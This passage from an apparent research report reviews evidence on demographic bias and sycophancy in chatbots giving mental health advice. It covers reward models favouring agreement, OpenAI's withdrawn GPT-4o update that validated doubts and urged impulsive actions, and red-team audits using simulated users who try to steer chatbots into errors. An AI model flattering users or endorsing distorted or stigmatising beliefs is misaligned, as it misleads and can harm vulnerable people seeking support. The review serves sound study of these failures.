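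This is only a suspicion, but the team has published the cases, so other researchers can check it. Until they do, the study is good evidence that models give consistent diagnoses when the symptoms are clear, but weaker evidence about how much race matters when they aren't.

The answer format may also have exaggerated the differences, as McCalla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model considers depression slightly more likely than anorexia for one patient and slightly less likely for another. If it must give a single diagnosis, it will choose depression for the first patient and anorexia for the second. If it could list several possibilities, both patients would get nearly the same list.

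### Similar diagnoses, different treatment

An earlier study, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya and colleagues, 2025), found that the patient's race affected the treatments that models suggested more than the diagnoses. The researchers gave ten psychiatric cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3. Each case had one version with no sign of race, one that implied the patient was African American and one that stated it. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the 120 answers.

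The models' diagnoses showed little bias, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. The bias was greatest in cases of schizophrenia, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*. The other cases involved depression, anxiety, eating disorders and ADHD.

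These findings could be compatible with real racial bias in the eating disorder study. If the ten cases were fairly clear, the models had little reason to vary the diagnosis, but they could still vary the treatment because several treatments can suit the same illness. The treatment may also matter more than the diagnosis to someone seeking advice.

The evidence is thin, though. Each model answered each version only once, for 120 answers in total. A model can give different treatment plans for the same case, and this design can't separate that random variation from an effect of race. The results also depend on two people's judgments of which plans were worse.

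### Whom do models assume to be depressed?

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) examined what models assume about people whose symptoms are not described. It gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 descriptions that combined race, gender identity, income and relationship status in 120 ways. Half the descriptions were in the third person, as a clinician might enter them, and half were in the first person. The models then filled in mental health questionnaires as the person described. Each model answered each description 30 times, giving 28,800 responses.

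One questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which rates eight symptoms of depression and gives a total score from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more usually counts as at least moderate depression. Keough compared the simulated scores with those of real American adults in a national health survey. The simulated scores in this table exclude transgender personas.

| Group | Average in the survey | Average in the simulations |
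|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 |

The models overstated depression in every group. They gave 18.2% of simulated people a score of 10 or above, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The survey may explain part of the gap, because people tend to admit fewer symptoms to an interviewer than on a form, and depression has become more common since most of the interviews. But the simulated scores were still too high when Keough compared them with a 2021–2023 survey in which people answered privately on a computer.

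Low-income people had the largest excess, at 5.48 points, but their descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Real low-income adults on Medicaid average 5.52. Using that average as the baseline reduces the excess to 4.21, about the same as for White people.

Transgender people had the highest scores, averaging 10.14 for women and 9.93 for men. The gap between transgender and cisgender people ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash. No comparable national figures exist for transgender Americans, so nobody can tell which model is most accurate.

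The simulation results on race give another reason to be cautious about the eating disorder study. Black and Hispanic adults have slightly higher depression scores than White adults in the survey, but these differences disappeared in the simulations. If models generally associated being Black or Latine with depression, the simulated scores for these groups should have been higher. The simulations also reproduced women's higher scores in the survey, whereas the models in the eating disorder study diagnosed depression more often in men. The two studies used mostly different models and very different tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

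Keough told the models to answer according to the statistics for each group, so relying on the group was not in itself an error.

### Why some studies find no bias

Reviews can make the evidence of bias look more consistent than it is. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, examined 24 studies published up to July 2024 and concluded that 22 had found bias. For race and ethnicity, they put the figure at 10 of 11. Yet their own summary lists three of those 11 as finding no significant racial difference in at least the main outcome:

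- GPT-3.5's healthcare texts had a similar tone for patients of different races.
- GPT-4's diagnoses were about equally accurate across racial groups in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*.
- Another study of GPT-4 found no significant racial bias in diagnosis, though the model recommended urgent care more often to older people.

Omar and colleagues also warn that researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no bias. Few of the 24 studies were about mental health, and all the models are now old.

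The most thorough null result comes from Young and Matthews (2026), *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, though it concerns physical pain. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them only through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and a smaller experiment in the same paper couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

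The correction matters because a researcher who makes 1,386 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 69 significant results by chance. Studies that make many comparisons without correcting will nearly always find some apparent bias.

Random variation between a model's answers can also look like bias. In Keough's simulations, two responses to the same prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. If a model changes its diagnosis in 10% of cases when the prompt stays the same, then a 10% rate of change when the prompt describes the patient as Black instead of White is no evidence of bias. Young and Matthews measured this random variation, but few other researchers do.

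Studies also differ in whether they count any change as bias or only a consistent disadvantage. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave three Chinese models 19 general medical cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. They ran every version 25 times, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the differences they found. In 11 of the 19 cases, these details significantly changed how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis. But the only consistent difference between groups was that the models ranked this diagnosis higher for insured patients. Averaging over all the cases might have shown no bias, even though a patient could still have received a worse answer because of their sex or ethnicity.

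*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* describes a 2024 study that used the same kind of word-matching test as the ADHD experiment and found gender bias, particularly against women, in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assessed borderline and narcissistic personality disorders. But Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan point out that a model forced to pick a gender may seem to have a preference even if it associates neither gender with the symptoms.

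The patient's group can have little effect on the diagnosis when the case is clear. The eating disorder study would have found no bias if it had used only its clear cases. People who describe their troubles to a chatbot seldom mention every symptom a diagnosis requires, so ambiguous cases are probably more realistic. But ambiguity doesn't always lead to bias. Pain has no objective test, and doctors' racial bias in treating it is well documented, yet Young and Matthews found no sign of the same bias in current models.

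## Does the learned preference for agreement distort psychological advice?

Chatbots often side too readily with users who ask about personal conflicts, and experiments suggest that this makes people less willing to apologise. Researchers have done much less to test whether chatbots also agree with users' stereotypes about mental illness.

This report covers agreement alongside stereotypes because a chatbot that agrees with a user's stereotype can give a stereotyped answer without having learned the stereotype itself. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists "sycophantic reflection of users' expressed biases" as one source of bias, alongside unrepresentative or stigmatising training text. There is also more direct evidence that people reward agreement in their ratings than that they reward any particular stereotype.

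### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features predicted the rater's choice correctly in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

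Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. But training can exaggerate a small preference. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, and 20% of a chatbot's answers agree with the user before training. The reweighting formula then gives 24% after training at β = 1 and 40% at β = 4.

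Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, perhaps partly because it rewards detail. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, so a typical sycophantic reply would be less convincing.

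*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined data much closer to psychological advice: 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters therefore seem to reward warmth in advice, but the evidence that they reward agreement with a mistaken belief comes mostly from other kinds of questions.

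### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

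The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and went ahead with the release. It had relied on users' approval to check a model that may have learned to seek approval too much. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

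This is probably the best public example of user feedback making a major chatbot more sycophantic, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account includes no test of the ratings alone. OpenAI also doesn't explain what its main reward signal consisted of, so another kind of human feedback may have kept sycophancy down before the update.

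Users of another chatbot, Claude, seem to reward similar behaviour. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. Among those that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than the baseline. But rated conversations are not typical, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone's beliefs had been distorted.

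### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the preference for agreement in public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. According to their theorem, light training would make agreement more common on those questions.

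Reward models differ widely in how often a user's wrong suggestion changes their preference. Fein and colleagues took cases in which five reward models had preferred the correct answer, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. The models stopped preferring the correct answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. They haven't tested this, but the possibility is worrying for psychological advice, because a user who thinks that depression is weakness may give a thumbs-down to a reply that disagrees.

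Preference data are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 open models, including pretrained models and versions of them from later stages of training. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even the pretrained models shifted towards it, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. The pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when the user simply objected, but all the later versions gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained models they came from.

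But this second habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 models, DPO then reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. A chatbot may therefore learn to back down by imitating example answers, and preference training can then strengthen or weaken the habit. These were small models choosing between lettered options, so the results may not apply to advice.

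The same comparison is harder with advice, because pretrained models often fail to write a usable reply. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored replies to 3,027 advice questions at each released stage of three open training pipelines, and many of the pretrained models' replies were degenerate.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. This figure combines three quite different tests:

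- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of answers that took a clear side. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it 87%. But typically fewer than a third of a model's answers took a clear side.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human figure was 0%, but only because the researchers had chosen posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A model that guessed would have scored about 50%.
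- On statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time when they took a clear side.

The Decoder quotes the example of someone who left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

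Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect users. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to approve or disapprove. The table shows the estimated effect of approval, compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

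| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the second experiment, participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but approval influenced both groups about equally.

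Participants gave higher quality ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends, so training a chatbot on such ratings would reward those replies.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. The disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. They recorded participants' intentions straight after the chat, not their later behaviour. Still, they randomly assigned participants to receive approval or disapproval, which makes this much stronger evidence about users than a test of models alone.

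The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested its models between March and August 2025. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a more recent audit, covers several generations of Google's Gemini up to Gemini 3. It found that 18.78% of replies received a passing verdict but still scored high for sycophancy, so a pass-or-fail test alone would have missed them. In Gemini 3, the more sycophantic replies also tended to be less truthful. Neither study covers the chatbots of late 2026, whose rates of sycophancy could be quite different.

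### When the user supplies the stereotype

Suppose a man writes that he has cried in his car before work every day this month, but that men should deal with these things themselves. A chatbot that tends to agree with users might praise his self-reliance and list ways to cope alone. The chatbot would then be accepting a stereotype that keeps men from getting help, even though the reply contains no insult and the chatbot might never have raised the idea itself.

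*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* lists "Depression is a sign of personal weakness" as an example of stigma. This belief is one of the most common forms of stigma in surveys of the public, yet Sankar and colleagues found no trace of it in the written reasoning of the models they tested. They warn that it might still appear in an open-ended conversation. An obvious way for that to happen would be for a user to state the belief as fact.

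In the closest test, by Fong and colleagues, models replying to members of a stigmatised group expressed stigma about twice as often if the user accepted the stigma. A tendency to agree with users would produce this difference. But only some of the messages concerned mental illness, and the study didn't compare models before and after preference training. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that prompts encouraging sycophancy led one open model to write more stereotyped text, though not about mental health.

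The claim that preference training makes chatbots endorse users' stigma about themselves is therefore an inference, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Agreeing with users usually makes them feel good, but here the two conflict. A chatbot that had learned to flatter would tell users who call themselves weak that they are not. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them. The fact that chatbots often side with users in personal conflicts is thus a poor guide to how they respond to self-criticism. The danger may be greater with stereotypes that users are proud of, such as the idea that men should solve their own problems.

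Agreement with self-criticism can also be hard to spot. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that constant exhaustion makes them feel like "just a useless person". The reply sounds gentle, but it accepts the label, because it treats the user's abilities as limited and advises them to avoid anything that might confirm this.

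Han and colleagues built their examples to test graders, so the examples don't measure how often chatbots write such replies. On a measure where 1 is perfect, an AI judge with a scoring guide got only 0.35 for identifying harmful replies. A method that used background data alone about each exchange got 0.40, and the team's best method got 0.65. If the AI graders used in training have the same weakness, they could reward replies like this one.

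### Accepting a feeling without endorsing a belief

Validation is part of good therapy, and some people defend chatbots for this reason. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' discussions of ChatGPT. One person who identified as a mental health professional supported the chatbot's affirming style, but others worried that it validated harmful thoughts or encouraged people to distance themselves from friends who were trying to help.

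Clinicians deal with this by treating feelings and beliefs differently. *Fatal deception* explains that a therapist validates a patient's emotions but challenges distorted thoughts. Dialectical behaviour therapy, for example, balances validation with problem-solving and strategies for change. The same distinction could apply to a chatbot's replies:

| The user's message | Feeling to accept | Belief to question |
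|---|---|---|
| "I'm depressed because I'm weak." | Shame and exhaustion | Depression is a fault of character |
| "Men should deal with this themselves." | Fear of being judged | Asking for help is a failure |
| "I'm just a useless person." | Hopelessness | A bad period shows what someone is worth |

By this standard, the extra emotional validation in the answers raters preferred is not itself a problem. *Position* (2026) argues that the problem arises when training rewards affirmation so broadly that models learn to confuse support with endorsement.

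Even a soothing answer can endorse a belief. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A chatbot that kindly goes through the unlikely ways this might happen treats the fear as reasonable. Treatment instead aims to help the patient discover that the feared outcome doesn't occur.

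A chatbot also has less information than a therapist for deciding which beliefs to question, because it often has only the user's account. Tahseen, a psychiatrist, explains that clinicians call it "collusion" to accept an unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's accounts or known patterns of illness. If a user writes that their family despises them, this could be a distortion caused by depression or an accurate description of a cruel family. Disputing it too quickly could be as harmful as agreeing, so the chatbot would do better to say how painful that sounds and ask what happened.

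The risk may grow over a long conversation, because the chatbot's earlier replies become part of the text it responds to. *Technological folie à deux* describes how this could create a loop in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's belief, and the user's next message makes further agreement more likely.

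## Have these biases harmed people who sought support?

No study has yet shown that a chatbot's bias made anyone's mental health worse, and few researchers have looked. Most researchers only compare a chatbot's answers. Whether a biased answer hurts someone depends on how the person interprets it, what they do next and how they are months later. The table sets out these levels, using the example of the gay user who complained about extra shifts and got a reply about rejection.

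| Level | What it would look like | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers differ | The reply blames rejection only if the user mentions being gay | Many tests, on dozens of models |
| 2. The user notices or feels misjudged | The user wonders why the chatbot brought this up | A few surveys and interviews |
| 3. The user decides or acts differently | The user joins a support group and never talks to the manager about the shifts | A few experiments, but not on stereotyped advice about a person's own troubles |
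| 4. The user's health suffers | The user is still sleeping badly months later | None that connects it to bias |

Evidence at one level does not prove the next. A user can reach the third level without passing through the second, because someone who sees only the reply about rejection has nothing to compare it with and may follow the advice without suspecting anything. Other users will notice a bad answer and ignore it.

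### 119 papers and 810 simulated conversations

The broadest survey of the evidence is *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. They found 3,137 papers and kept the 119 on mental health harms from chatbots that run on language models. Bias is one of the most common concerns in this literature. Of 32 papers that discuss harms in general terms, 12 mention bias or discrimination, and 12 mention false information. But they call this work speculative, because it is unclear how often bias occurs when people ask about their mental health and how it affects them.

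The review also covers 29 empirical papers on chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen tested chatbots on invented cases or standard questions, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots. Nobody had measured harm to users, and the review calls the causal link between a bad answer and a user's mental health "unresearched".

The review's conclusion about frequency is slightly too pessimistic. The audit by Goel and colleagues, for example, gives rates of distress attribution for particular models. But the researchers themselves added the identities to the posts, so the rate in real conversations is still unknown. The review's raters agreed only moderately about which papers to include, and they didn't assess the papers' quality. They also deliberately left out papers on benefits, so the review can't show that chatbots do more harm than good.

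Another large study appeared in *Nature Medicine* the same month. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 810 conversations, none of which involved a real user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief. It was also told to steer the chatbot towards a mistake. The team ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, and AI judges scored the results.

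The study by Weilnhammer and colleagues barely measured bias. One of its 13 mental health scores covered stigma and invalidation (dismissing what a person feels), but the main results use an overall score for concerning behaviour. The researchers didn't compare demographic groups, and they state that their simulated users can't support conclusions about sex or gender.

Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The users with psychosis also wrote different messages, so this comparison isn't a counterfactual audit and doesn't establish unequal treatment by diagnosis. A further analysis found that high scores for stigma tended to go with high scores for endorsing harm to others, and that conversations about psychosis and mania tended to show this pattern. This hints at extra stigma towards these users, but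 the analysis doesn't isolate stigma.

The scores seem reasonable. The AI judge's ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while clinicians' ratings correlated with each other's at 0.41. Newer chatbots also tended to do better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All of this is evidence about the chatbots' answers, which is the first level.

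### Users who feel misjudged

The scoping review describes a survey of 283 people with mental health problems who used chatbot companions. Their bad experiences included discrimination, manipulation and harmful content. The review doesn't give a percentage for discrimination, so this shows only that some users felt discriminated against.

In interviews, people with mental health problems have complained about privacy, bad advice, invented facts and a lack of real empathy. One review's summary of these complaints does not include bias, but users may not notice bias because they rarely see a second reply to compare with their own.

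In earlier studies, the people who noticed bias had help. The autistic adults interviewed by Wohn and colleagues saw results that compared advice with and without a disclosure. The peer counsellors who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues had training and tested the models repeatedly.

The review also cites a survey that suggests harmful content is rare in regular users' conversations with companion chatbots. But users can only report what they recognise as harmful, so surveys like this are much better at detecting insults than plausible explanations based on stereotypes.

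### Biased advice about a mental health emergency

The best experiment on how people respond to biased advice is reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). In 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

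The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as White or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants decided without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model, in either an unbiased version or one that was much more likely to suggest the police for Black or Muslim men. Some of them saw a recommendation to call the police or send medical help, while others saw only a flag on calls that carried a risk of violence.

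The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the man's group made no difference, and a higher ratio means participants were more likely to call the police for Black men than for White men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
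| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people, Black men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for the biased recommendation differ reliably from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against this bias.

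The wording strongly affected whether people followed the biased model. A recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that people would call by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among lay people, while the flag had no measurable effect on either group. The evidence that flags prevent racial bias is weaker than Adam and colleagues suggest. Among clinicians, the plausible range for the effect of race was 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, and these ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The difference between recommendations and flags is clearer for Muslim men.

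This experiment is good evidence that a biased model can make people treat others unequally when they show no such bias on their own. But the researchers deliberately trained GPT-2 to be biased, using 2,000 short sentences, so it doesn't measure how biased ordinary chatbots are. Stating the man's race outright may also have made participants more cautious and hidden biases they already had.

The participants were also making decisions about strangers. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own sleep knows far more about their life than the participants knew about the callers in the hotline summaries, which should make bad advice easier to reject, though distress might make it harder. The experiment applies more directly to a user who asks what to do about a brother or neighbour who is behaving strangely. In that case the brother or neighbour is at risk, not the user who reads the answer,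 and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

A stereotype could also influence the care of patients who have never used a chatbot. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* notes that some mental health professionals already use generative AI in their work, and that people often trust its answers too much.

#### After the advice stops

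Biased advice can also have a lasting effect, at least in a simple task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or light cells. A supposed AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images but the wrong answer for all ten images with a 40 to 60 split.

In the first experiment, students who had the AI's help misjudged an average of 2.2 of those ten images, compared with 0.7 among students who worked alone. In the second, people who had worked with the AI learned a false rule from its usually correct advice, and they kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped.

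A user might absorb a stereotype from a generally helpful chatbot in the same way, but this is a guess. The task involved coloured dots and an unfamiliar disease, whereas most people already have views about depression or their own family. The students in the first experiment still got most of the difficult images right when the AI assisted them.

The research on agreement comes closer to personal advice. Approving replies made people less willing to make amends in their own conflicts, but the cause was approval rather than a stereotype. An experiment on stereotyped advice would give people with real but mild troubles a reply that either does or doesn't blame those troubles on their identity, then ask what they plan to do and check on them later.

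### Stigma and the decision to seek help

Bias could also damage health indirectly. A chatbot might strengthen a user's belief that mental illness is shameful. The user might then avoid seeing a doctor, and the illness might last longer. Longer periods without treatment are associated with worse outcomes in psychosis, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorders.

Clement, Schauman and colleagues (2015), in *What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?*, reviewed 144 studies with about 90,000 participants. In the 56 studies that measured the association, people with more stigma were less inclined to seek help. The median effect was −0.27 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. It fell to −0.18 when they excluded the weakest third of the studies.

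Much of this effect comes from studies of attitudes and intentions, where the median was −0.52. The median was close to zero in studies of whether people had actually sought help. A chatbot that made users less willing to see a therapist, as measured by a questionnaire, might therefore have much less effect on whether they see one.

Still, many people say stigma is a reason they don't seek help. In the typical study of such barriers, 32% of participants worried about confidentiality or about having to disclose their problems, and between 21% and 23% mentioned shame, other people's judgment or discrimination at work. Stigma's effect may be much larger for some groups. In samples of Asian Americans, the median association between stigma and seeking help was −1.20.

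A later meta-analysis by Schnyder, Panczak and colleagues, *Association between mental health-related stigma and active help-seeking*, combined 27 studies with 31,677 participants. It considered only whether people in the general population had sought professional help.

| Type of stigma | Odds ratio for seeking help | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to seeking help | 0.80 | 0.73–0.88 |
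| Stigma towards people with mental illness | 0.82 | 0.69–0.98 |
| Stigma about oneself | 0.88 | 0.76–1.03 |
| Belief that the public is prejudiced | 0.97 | 0.93–1.02 |

If 20% of people with less stigma towards mental illness seek help, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 17% of those with more stigma do. The studies used different scales, so "more stigma" doesn't mean a fixed amount. Most of them also measured stigma and help-seeking at the same time, so some people may have had less stigma because they had good experiences of treatment. The few studies that followed people over time found no significant effect of stigma towards others on help-seeking.

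The reviews' findings are least certain for self-stigma, which matters here because a chatbot's reply to someone who is ashamed of their depression could easily reinforce that shame. Clement and colleagues found a small but consistent negative association between self-stigma and seeking help, but Schnyder and colleagues' result could be due to chance.

No study has shown that a chatbot's ordinary replies worsen users' own stigma and that those users then seek less help than others. Most experiments on chatbots and stigma test whether chatbots can reduce it. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes several chatbots that researchers designed for this purpose, for example by simulating contact with a person who has a mental illness. After using these chatbots, people blamed those with mental illnesses less and wanted less distance from them. *From Interaction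 to Attitude* (2025) also describes such chatbots as effective. Other conversations with chatbots could presumably increase stigma, but these studies don't test that.

Ordinary chatbots might even help people get past the shame of asking for support. In an opinion piece, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which members of the armed forces reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment. They argue that this openness avoids stigma rather than reducing it, because a person may tell a chatbot about their depression and still hide it from their doctor and family. Talking to a chatbot could be a first step towards treatment or a substitute for it, and they call for research on which happens.

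### Trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms

People who use chatbots for support may also get better. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes what is probably the best-known trial. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. In the Therabot group, symptoms of depression fell by about 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

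Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, and expecting to get better may explain more of it. Clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in. Therabot is also a research prototype that the public can't download, so its results are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

A meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials by Sohn and colleagues found small average improvements of 0.31 standard deviations in depression and 0.28 in anxiety. However, 35 of the trials had a high risk of statistical bias, mainly because participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot. Trials with disappointing results for depression also seem to have gone unpublished. An earlier study by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial benefit after three months.

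The effect on depression was strongest among people who already had symptoms. But an overall average can't show whether the benefit was equal across races, genders or sexual orientations. Suppose four-fifths of the participants belong to a majority group and improve by 0.35, while the rest improve by 0.15. The average is 0.31 (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15), although the minority improves less than half as much as the majority. A trial the size of Therabot's would have too few people in most minority groups to detect such a gap.

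These trials also test whether a chatbot is better than waiting. To learn whether bias does harm, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same chatbot, one of them less biased, and measure symptoms separately for each group. According to the scoping review, randomised trials of harm are often unethical. This one needn't be, because researchers could give one group an existing chatbot and the other a less biased version, without making any chatbot worse.

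### Biased compared with whom?

The alternative to a chatbot may be a person who is also biased. Moore and colleagues compared the survey answers of the models they tested with those of 1,171 Americans surveyed in 2018. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the Americans towards depression, and about as much towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia.

That comparison is hard to trust. By the team's scoring, the public showed less stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards someone with ordinary daily troubles, which is very odd. The respondents were also members of the public, not therapists.

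The evidence on whether professionals are biased is mixed. Doctors have shown racial bias in treating pain, but the models tested by Young and Matthews did not. The clinicians in the hotline experiment, however, treated Black and White men about equally until a biased model advised them.

A fair test would send the same requests for help to therapists and chatbots, changing only the writer's name or stated group. It would also have to record whether therapists replied and offered appointments, since they can discriminate by ignoring a request or claiming to have no free appointments. Chatbots seem much less prone to this kind of exclusion, since refusals hardly depended on the user's identity in the audit by Goel and colleagues.

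For many people, the realistic alternative to a language model is no professional help. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that the global median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. A slightly stereotyped reply that also offers sound advice about sleep may well be better than nothing. It may still be worse than the reply another user gets to the same message, which is unfair even if both users benefit.

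A popular chatbot can give the same slanted explanation to everyone who mentions a particular identity, so even a low rate of harm could affect many people. A biased therapist affects a limited number of patients, who can sometimes find someone else.

### Deaths and crises

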